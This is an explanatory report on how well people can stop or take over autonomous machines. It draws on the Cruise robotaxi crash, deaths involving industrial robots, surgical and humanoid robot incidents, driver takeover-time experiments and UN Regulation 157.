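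According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The first stop was right but late. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, because the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and the software had lost track of her just before the impact. The car was meant to pull out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition after a side impact, so it headed for the kerb. A mapping error contributed to the decision.

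The car dragged the woman about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. The car might have continued dragging her for as much as 30 m if her body had not made a wheel slip.

No human could realistically have prevented the second movement. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, and practised volunteers in Helander and colleagues' robot-arm experiment took five times as long to hit a button they were waiting to press. By the time the remote staff in Arizona connected, one of them said, the car was "already pulling over to the side". Koopman's main lesson is that the car should have waited briefly for their help. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

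Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The defect was that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay put, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the update.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so quickly because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from news reports, a California legislative hearing and city filings. It sorts 11 entries by which part of the driving system fell short: perception (sensing and recognising), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). Seven entries involve control, six planning and five perception, with most involving two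 of the three.

Two of the cases show that a stop that is sensible for one car can still obstruct the street. In Austin, several robotaxis pulled over for a storm and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco's North Beach district, about ten stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of narrow streets and could not be moved. Cars that share software and a network can break down together, which rarely happens with human-driven cars.

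The collection shows that such stops happen but gives little indication of how often. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that no central system records these incidents. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing. An entry may describe one event or a repeated pattern, and a rate cannot be calculated without a count of all the stops that went well.

Some entries also don't fit the title. One concerns a delivery robot, and at least three concern vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still, including one that drove away from police. Another is the Cruise crash, which Tandon and colleagues blame on a "sudden stop" that caused more harm. The published investigation indicates that the added harm came from the car moving again after it had stopped.

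### The case for simply stopping

Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and people nearby can see it and walk round it. Stopping is also the easiest behaviour to verify, because a tester can measure whether the car reaches zero speed within a set distance and stays there. To verify a pull-over, the tester must also check that the car finds a free space, estimates the gaps in traffic and detects anyone in the way, in every kind of street. Cruise's pull-over failed at these extra tasks, and the remedy was to make the car do less.

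This is a good argument for making a stop the default, but it says nothing about how long the car should stay there. That depends on a comparison. Suppose that m is the risk of moving the car, t is the wait for help, and r₁ and r₂ are the risks per minute of standing where it is and where it could go. Moving is worthwhile if

m < (r₁ − r₂)t

On a quiet street, staying stopped carries little risk, so the car can wait. In a fast motorway lane, staying stopped is dangerous, and a short move to the hard shoulder may be worth the risk. If the car has hit someone its sensors can no longer detect, moving is so risky that it should stay where it is until a person has checked.

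*Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the choices a remote operator has after a car has reached its minimal risk condition. If the car has stopped on the hard shoulder, the risk is only slightly above the acceptable level, so the operator doesn't have to decide immediately. If it has stopped in a lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

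### Choosing a safe state

Pressing an emergency stop conveys only "stop", so the designer must decide in advance what the machine will do. The table lists reasonable choices for the cases above and what each requires.

| Situation | Safe state | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, empty gripper | Brakes on, power off | Brake springs |
| Arm holding a heavy part | Arm still, part held | A grip that needs no power |
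| Arm pressing on a person | Pressure released, then still | A way to back off or free the joints |
| Walking humanoid | Step finished, robot lowered, then power off | Battery, sensors and balance control |
| Drone in flight | Landed away from people | Rotors and navigation |
| Car that may have hit someone | Stationary until a person has checked | Brakes and a link to remote staff |
| Faulty car in a fast lane | On the hard shoulder, if it can get there | Steering, brakes and sensing |

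One choice per machine is not enough, because the safe choice also depends on where the machine is. A humanoid can raise its arms harmlessly in an open aisle, but the same movement beside a conveyor causes a collision. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that designers define approved exit states for a robot's actions, then test them by withdrawing permission to act at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the plan. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation and found a failure about one time in three.

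The designer must also specify who can end the safe state. When the Cruise car stopped after a collision, its own software ended the stop after 50 milliseconds. The car had no equivalent of the manual reset on a factory machine.

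## What do accidents with factory, humanoid and service robots show?

In the best-documented deaths caused by factory robots, nobody stopped the machine in time. Either the victim was alone or the people nearby could not work the controls. Most victims were inside the robot's working area when it moved, and it often struck them from behind. National injury statistics are consistent with this pattern but can't confirm it, because they don't record whether anyone tried to stop the robot.

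### The death at Ford in 1979

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where one-ton robotic vehicles fetched parts from a tall storage rack. In January 1979 he climbed into the rack while the vehicles were still running, and one vehicle's arm hit him, killing him instantly.

Accounts differ on why Williams was there. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, write that workers thought the robot was too slow and that Williams went in to help speed up the work. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the inventory system had a fault and he was fetching parts by hand. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that he went in to investigate a malfunction. The sources also differ on the date. The court gives 26 January, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January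 25th* gives 25 January.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) records that the robot went on working and nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes. An emergency stop on the rack would probably not have saved him, because the arm came from behind and pressing a button after the blow would have been too late. The override that could have saved him was switching off the vehicles before anyone climbed into the rack.

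His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Litton eventually paid damages in a settlement and tried to recover the money from Ford (Levin, 1989, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*).

### When colleagues were there

Kenji Urada died in 1981 in front of colleagues at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the arm's power, but he jumped over it and then accidentally started the robot. According to Posch, who draws on press reports, his colleagues did not know the controls or realize that opening the fence would turn the robot off, so they had to wait for someone who could stop it. They were close enough to stop it themselves, but the fence was less obvious as a stop than a large red button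 would have been.

There was more time for a rescue in the accident that killed a die-cast operator in Michigan in July 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the accident, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated. The operator, who was 34 and had 15 years' experience, went inside the safety rail while the robot was running, possibly to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

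The man at the next machine couldn't see where the operator was trapped, and went to look only because he had heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers then tried several times to move the robot with its teach pendant, but failed. Someone fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the operator, who died five days later.

A quicker rescue might well have saved him. The coroner found no visible signs of crushing, and the cause of death was brain damage after his heart and breathing stopped. But an ordinary emergency stop might not have freed him, because someone had to make the robot back away.

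Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the operator's own behaviour may have been the major factor, because he had taken a training course weeks earlier and had ignored warnings from co-workers. That seems a little harsh, because the rail left gaps of about 80 and 48 cm that a person could walk through, and the company replaced it with a fence after his death. The pole that created the fatal trap was a safety device, installed to limit the arm if it moved erratically.

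They compare the case with four deaths in Japan, one of which is probably Urada's. All five victims were experienced workers who had gone in to fix something when a robot struck them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. In one of the Japanese cases, a colleague started a welding robot without realising someone was still within its reach. The colleague could have stopped the robot at any moment but didn't know there was a reason to.

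### What the larger counts record

Five cases may not be representative, so larger collections are a useful check. Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH count. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses OSHA's reports of severe injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses Korean government records.

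| Source | Place and period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | Deaths at work involving a robot | 41 |
| Business Insurance | US, 1992–2015 | Robot-related deaths at work | 61 |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | Accidents causing severe injury | 77 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured an operator | 369 |

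In 32 of the 41 deaths Layne studied, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the job in 17 of these, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs take people past the fence, to places where the robot's designers didn't expect anyone to be.

The Korean figures are similar. Of the accidents, 43 per cent happened during maintenance and 46 per cent during normal operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that those during operation also tended to involve something abnormal. In a typical case, a worker removed a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

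Reaction time mattered little for these workers. They could have shut the robot down before going in and locked the switch so that nobody could turn it back on. Layne recommends this for non-routine work. Lee and colleagues blame routine and tight deadlines for the failure to do so. They attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, and the largest group of these, 148, to people entering dangerous places. That category shows where the victim was, but not why the job required someone to be there or whether stopping the robot first was practical. In another 13 cases, the unsafe act was somebody else operating the robot.

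The records give little information on how often victims were inside a guarded area. A robot cell, cage or light curtain appears in 10 of the 41 American death narratives. In Ohio, the robot was caged in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, but Suresh and colleagues could not tell in the other 590, more than half of the claims. None of the five counts shows how many victims were alone or how many could not reach a stop.

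Older surveys suggest that only a minority of robot injuries involve unauthorised entry. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) gives the share as 11.2 per cent in a Japanese survey and 5.1 per cent in a Swedish one. In both surveys, the largest share of injuries happened during programming or repair.

In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. Robots became much more common worldwide over roughly the same period, so the risk per robot may have fallen even faster, but the study lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate a rate. Many of the claims had nothing to do with stopping a robot. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as lifting parts, and in about a fifth the robot was not powered.

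### Robots that start again

People have no reason to override a robot that is standing still. According to Layne, several of the deaths that state and federal investigators examined in detail began with a stationary robot. In a Washington State warehouse, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. In another case, an injection-moulding machine began its next automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In a third, a light sensor was accidentally tripped, which caused a robotic platform to strike a worker.

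To prevent these accidents, someone would have had to stop the robot before it moved, while everything still looked safe. The accidents could also happen without a malfunction, because a robot waiting for a part or a clear path is programmed to resume once it has one.

Mobile robots can be harder to stop safely because the switch may be on the machine. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) advises staying out of the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power, but this worker had to enter the risk zone to use the switch. It also suggests having a spotter, who can help notice the danger but also needs a way to stop the machine from a distance.

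### Taking over from a surgical robot

Conditions for an override are much better in surgery. Most surgical robots copy the movements of a surgeon at a console, the patient lies still, and a trained team stands beside the table. If the robot fails, the team can remove its instruments and finish the operation without it.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. Surgical teams interrupted the procedure in 1,104 of them, about 10 per cent. Of all reports, 7.3 per cent involved switching to a non-robotic technique, 3.1 per cent restarting the system and 2.5 per cent rescheduling the operation, with some overlap. Instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6 per cent of reports.

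These numbers show that people regularly take over from robots in operating theatres. They don't measure how often takeover succeeds, because a report may concern a fault that needed no takeover, and hospitals don't report every fault. They are also hard to apply to a factory, where the person in danger is often the only one who knows that anything is wrong.

### Humanoids in public

The evidence on humanoids is much weaker. Most of it is short videos, which rarely show who had a stop control or what happened before filming began.

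A humanoid robot thrashed about on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which cited a video from the Chinese site Cnwest. *Humanoid robot loses control during the race* (Williams, 2026) describes what may be the same robot. In that account, the robot had lost its remote connection and engineers struggled to bring it under control.

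If that is right, the robot did the opposite of what the humanoid in Siemens' tests did when it lost communications. But Williams names no witness or engineer as the source for the claim about the connection. It is unclear who held a stop control, whether anyone pressed it and how long the thrashing lasted.

A second video from the same week shows a humanoid sprinting into a padded wall, stumbling backwards and falling in a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, says this happened during practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, while Williams says it happened at the World Robot Conference. Landymore reports that the robot was still at top speed well past the finish line. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies it as a Unitree H1 and says it veered off course. Landymore's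 outlet, Futurism, could not confirm that the video was genuine, though footage from several angles suggests it was.

The organisers' padded wall was probably a better safeguard than any stop button. If the robot was running at 10 m/s, roughly the pace of an elite sprinter, it would have covered 5 m in the half-second a person might take to react. If its centre of mass was 0.9 m above the ground, its capture point, where it would have to place its foot to come to a stop, would have been about 3 m ahead, so it would have needed several steps to slow down. Cutting the power would have made it fall at full speed. The rules for the 2026 games also required robots to complete their runs autonomously, so a person at the trackside might have had no role except to stop the robot. It is unknown whether anyone there had a control to do so.

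In September a humanoid kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed the robot to mimic human movements, and it seemed to malfunction. The engineer lost the remote when it might have been needed. Even a remote that continually sends a "safe to run" signal might keep sending it from the floor. An enabling switch would have stopped the robot as soon as the remote left the engineer's hand. It is unclear whether the remote had one, or whether a colleague had a second stop control.

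The following month, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a public event in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the company had not commented. A flip that lifts a robot by half a metre keeps it in the air for about 0.6 seconds. A stop command during that time cannot land it safely on its feet, so an override would have been useful only if it had called off the flip beforehand.

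These videos can't be used to estimate how often people fail to stop a humanoid, because a robot catching fire gets millions of views, while people have little reason to post a video of one halting when an engineer presses a button.

### Why the stop so often fails

An unreachable button is the most obvious problem, but moving it closer would help only some of the victims. The Michigan operator was pinned by the chest and could not have pressed anything behind him. In a January 2020 entry in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a robot pusher repeatedly struck a worker's feet. The one-line summary doesn't explain why the blows continued, but evidently neither the worker nor anyone else stopped the machine after the first one.

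Working alone adds to the danger, because a trapped person then depends on someone happening to find them. ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really* describes a case in which a robot entered a woman's work area and killed her, and her colleagues found her only afterwards. A lawsuit alleges that several safety mechanisms failed. Nobody could explain how the robot had got there.

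Other injuries happen too fast for anyone to stop the robot. In the accidents that Sanders and colleagues studied, finger amputations were among the main injuries from stationary robots. Even the practised volunteers in Helander and colleagues' experiment let the faster arm overrun by more than the length of most fingers. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, so that a sensor triggers the stop instead of a person.

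In other accidents, someone bypassed the stop or nobody had fitted one. Urada jumped a fence that would have cut the power, and Williams' family said that his robot had no safety mechanisms. People tend to bypass a stop when it makes an ordinary task slow or awkward, and a designer can often foresee that, so an accident like Urada's may not be the worker's fault alone.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

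US injury statistics have had no code for robots, which is the basic obstacle to learning from these accidents. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* criticizes this gap and adds that injury data systems lack detail on how robot accidents happened. Researchers therefore have to search for keywords, and the results depend heavily on what they accept as a robot accident. OSHA's list for the keyword "robot" includes an employee who died of natural causes. NIOSH's earlier count found 61 deaths up to 2015, while Layne, covering two more years, confirmed only 41 and still believed that some were missing.

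Official accounts can miss cases entirely. In 1985, CDC described the Michigan operator's death as the first documented robot-related fatality in the United States, based on the information available to NIOSH. Robert Williams had died in a robot accident in the same state more than five years earlier.

Better coding would give a more reliable count of accidents, and dividing that count by the number of robots would give an accident rate. Sanderson and colleagues cite a rate of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. The failure rate of human override needs a different denominator, which also includes the times someone successfully stopped the robot.

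Those successes rarely appear in injury records, because nobody got hurt. Suppose a country records 100 accidents in which no one stopped the robot in time. Human override worked half the time if there were 200 dangerous moments in all, but 99 per cent of the time if there were 10,000. Records of the 100 accidents, however detailed, cannot show which rate is correct.

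## How quickly can a person take over?

When an automated car in a driving simulator signals the driver to take over, people take about three seconds on average to steer or brake. They take several times as long to drive properly again, and the slowest drivers may not have responded by the time the car reaches an obstacle. Data from experiments include successful takeovers, which accident records leave out.

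### What the experiments time

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the automation drives. The researchers supply a distraction, such as a newspaper, a film or a text message to write. Then the car meets something it can't handle, perhaps two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, and issues a takeover request, usually with a sound. The time budget runs from that request until the car would hit the obstacle or, for a problem such as missing lane markings, until the automation can no longer drive.

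Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate control input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2° or presses the brake pedal past 10 per cent, thresholds that Gold and colleagues used in 2013. They judge the quality of the driving that follows by how close the car came to a collision, how sharply it braked or swerved, and how well it kept to its lane.

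In Gold's experiment, the car was travelling at 120 km/h with a time budget of 7 seconds, so the obstacle was 233 m away when the request came. Drivers took 2.89 seconds on average to take over, according to the review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. By then the car had covered 96 m, which left 137 m in which to brake or change lanes.

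Takeover time starts at the request, so it doesn't include the time the car needs to detect a problem. It also doesn't cover failures without a warning, which a person has to notice unaided.

### From 26 drivers to 129 studies

Early research concentrated on emergencies, but *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied routine takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Its 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and had no deadline for taking over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took longer when they had been reading, and their times varied more. At the experiment's speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 m in the shortest time and 800 m in the longest.

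Eriksson warned that a lead time of 7 seconds, taken from emergency experiments, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when neither was needed. The experiment may also have underestimated how long drivers need to take over. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had little time to become absorbed in the newspaper or forget that another request was coming.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the quickest experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, people had a one-minute countdown.

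To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where everything else stayed the same.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
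| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. There is good evidence that holding a device delays takeover, but the size of the delay is uncertain. The estimate fell to about 0.6 seconds in a statistical model that accounted for several factors at once. Part of the delay is the time the driver needs to put the device down and move both arms to the wheel.

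These averages are hard to apply to real driving because many of the recorded takeovers were not a person's first. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. An owner whose car prompts a takeover once every few months will be closer to the slower, first-time figure.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

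### Why more time makes people slower

The main effect of giving drivers more time to take over is that they take longer to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing, as research on ordinary braking does, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they have reason to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the controls. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The very long times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment therefore partly reflect drivers who saw no need to hurry.

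A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because people respond fastest when a crash is close. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should use longer-range sensors to give drivers more time, rather than aim for quick takeovers for their own sake.

The review by Liang and colleagues covers 100 articles, six of them earlier reviews, and identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time. They include features of the situation, such as the road, the traffic, the weather and the design of the automation, and features of the driver, such as age, tiredness, workload and trust in the system. In one of the experiments it tabulates, heavier traffic alone raised the average takeover time for young drivers with no other task from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds. In another, the averages for seven warnings that used different combinations of light, sound and vibration all lay between 1.88 and 2.56 seconds,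 so improving the warning further may save little time.

Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left to deal with the situation after the first input. Recommended time budgets in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. From ten of these experiments, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. On those figures, the first input comes less than a third of the way through a recommended time budget.

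The 6-second buffer depends partly on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest they had tried, or longer still. One study that recommended 15 seconds also raises the average, and without it the buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

A time budget can also be too long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and they may be less alert. Liang and colleagues hypothesize an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the time budget grows, peaks and then slowly declines, but they leave it to others to measure. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* offers some support, reporting faster takeovers when the interval in a two-stage warning was 5 or 7 seconds than when it was 3 or 9. However, this result is about speed, not how well people drove, and the interval made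 no difference to drivers who scored high on neuroticism. In another experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

If the right time budget differs between people and situations, the car could adapt it. It would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from sensors that track the driver's eyes and hands, then send the request early enough. However, the car can't send a request before it detects the problem. At 130 km/h, a 15-second time budget requires the car to recognise an obstacle from 540 m away.

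### Hands return before awareness

Putting hands on the wheel is almost a reflex. Liang and colleagues don't count it as a takeover because it takes about the same time in very different situations. They use a stricter measure, the first conscious input, but even that is weak evidence that the driver understands the road. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds to take over had poor situation awareness, even though they made their first input with more than half of that time left.

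*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the two stages separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button (range 1.95 to 5.55) and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle (range 0.05 to 21.20). The average total was about 7 seconds, which is the full time budget that researchers most often test. The second stage varied more than four times as much as the first, so a study that stops timing at the button press misses most of the differences between drivers.

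*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* divides the takeover into three phases and compares four scenarios of increasing urgency. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Scenario | Reaction | Control | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least urgent) | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 14.3 |
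| 4 (most urgent) | 0.9 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 17.7 |

Drivers reacted fastest in the most urgent scenario, but they also took the longest to recover from it, nearly 18 seconds in all. The time budget affected how soon they reacted, and traffic density affected how long the control phase lasted.

The car's speed can mislead an observer in the same way. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, speed dropped at the takeover and seemed to settle about two seconds later. It then rose again and did not settle until eight seconds after the takeover.

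### Why the average is the wrong design figure

In 2016, Körber and colleagues tested how quickly drivers took over when given 7 seconds. Younger drivers in moderate traffic with no distracting task averaged 3.32 seconds, just under half the time allowed, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds.

Takeover times usually bunch together at the fast end and trail off in a long tail of slow responses. If Körber's drivers followed a log-normal curve, a common way to describe such a tail, the carmaker would have to wait this long for them:

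| Share of drivers who have made a first input | Time after the request (s) |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.0 |
| 95 per cent | 6.0 |
| 99 per cent | 8.0 |
| 99.9 per cent | 11.0 |

When the car reaches the obstacle after 7 seconds, about 2.3 per cent of drivers would not yet have touched the controls. The drivers studied were young and undistracted, so drivers in general would probably do worse.

Drivers who take over before the deadline also need time to avoid the obstacle. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds for this and found that at least 4 seconds were necessary to keep collisions within their target rate. A 7-second time budget with a 4-second buffer leaves only 3 seconds for the first input, and about half of the drivers in the example would miss that. The two experiments differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the average takeover time is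 a poor measure of safety.

The share of slow drivers depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. If takeover times followed a symmetrical bell curve with the same average and spread, only 0.5 per cent of drivers would exceed 7 seconds. *ViE-Take*, which times drivers until they press a button on the steering wheel, reports a bell curve, possibly because pressing a button requires no judgement about the road. Small experiments can't establish the tail's shape. Many have about 20 participants, and a group that size would more often than not include nobody from the slowest one in 44.

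Published average takeover times also leave out some of the most important cases, the drivers who never respond and so have no time to record. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the average look better than it should. They decline to name a safe time budget because real crashes may come from cases too rare for any experiment, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. One useful warning for designers is that conditions with a slower average in their data nearly always have a wider spread as well.

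### What the car must do if nobody responds

Regulators still have to set a takeover time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a later supplement as adopted.

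Under the 2023 text, a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", starts this sequence:

1. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not normally stop. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
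4. Once it has stopped, it must not move off again until a person acts.

A driver can override the system at any point in the sequence.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in the first 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 m. When a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough to stop before the handover point. That means sending it more than half a kilometre ahead at 130 km/h, compared with about 200 m at the original limit of 60 km/h.

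The 10 seconds are longer than most of the time budgets in the experiments, and in the example based on Körber's drivers, only about 0.2 per cent would take longer. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would still have been too late. At 70 mph, the car would have stopped after about 18 seconds, nearly 8 seconds before that driver took control.

What the car does during the 10 seconds matters more than their length. In most experiments, the car hits the obstacle unless the driver acts. The regulation requires the system to keep driving, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must send a takeover request as soon as it detects the problem, but it must not wait for the driver to deal with it. Safety therefore depends on the car being able to stop itself, while the driver takes over so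 that the journey can continue.

This arrangement is weakest when the car breaks down. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, the car may begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows it to miss some requirements. A driver might then have to help with almost no notice. If the car can't change lanes while stopping, it will have to stop in its current lane.

The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. This should detect a long sleep, but a driver who dozed off 20 seconds ago could still count as available.

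### Taking over a robot arm

Measurements of takeover time are much rarer for robots other than cars. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* applies the car researchers' method to a train, measuring the time from the warning to the driver's first action. For robot arms, the most useful figure comes from a system for tightening pipe bolts in areas of scientific facilities that are too dangerous for people.

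In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025), an operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping a robot arm to controlling it by hand, over 20 trials. The operator watched the arm through a camera and a 3D display, and stopped it when something went wrong. The operator then took over with a hand-held stylus, which had to be lined up with the tool before the arm would follow its movements. The stylus also let the operator feel the forces on the tool.

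The lower end of that range is close to the average for car drivers, but a driver's time includes understanding the request and deciding what to do. The operator had already noticed the fault and stopped the arm before the timing began, so the 3 to 10 seconds were spent mainly on gaining control. Pagliara and colleagues say that automatic alignment of the stylus would shorten the handover, but it would require more expensive hardware and add another part that could fail.

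The test conditions were also favourable. The same experienced, trained operator did every trial over a local network with almost no delay, and the researchers had planned the faults. Even so, one of the 20 attempts to tighten the bolt under manual control failed. The arm collided with itself, and the operator didn't notice, although the display showed the arm's full posture. Like the drivers, the operator had control but lacked full situation awareness.

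Finishing the job can take far longer than gaining control. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment where operators installed components entirely by remote control. Individual problems there delayed the work by between 12 seconds and more than 10 minutes, mostly because of small misalignments.

A slow takeover is much less dangerous for this arm than for a car. A car keeps moving during the handover, but the operator stops the arm first, so a 10-second takeover loses only a little working time. Stopping first should also suit any mobile robot that can safely stand still, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, but it would not suit a humanoid in mid-step.

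## Will a person who is watching notice in time?

With a takeover request, a person knows when to act. Without one, the person has to spot the fault by watching the machine, and people are bad at this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a drive that included both situations. The safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, took control 3 seconds after an alert warned her that the automation was switching off, and she soon switched it back on. About 19 minutes after that, the car drove towards a woman crossing the road. This time no alert came until it was too late, and the safety driver looked up only about a second before the impact.

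### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why watching a machine is a hard job. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't automate, which usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention to an uneventful scene for more than about half an hour. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

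Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to step in, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

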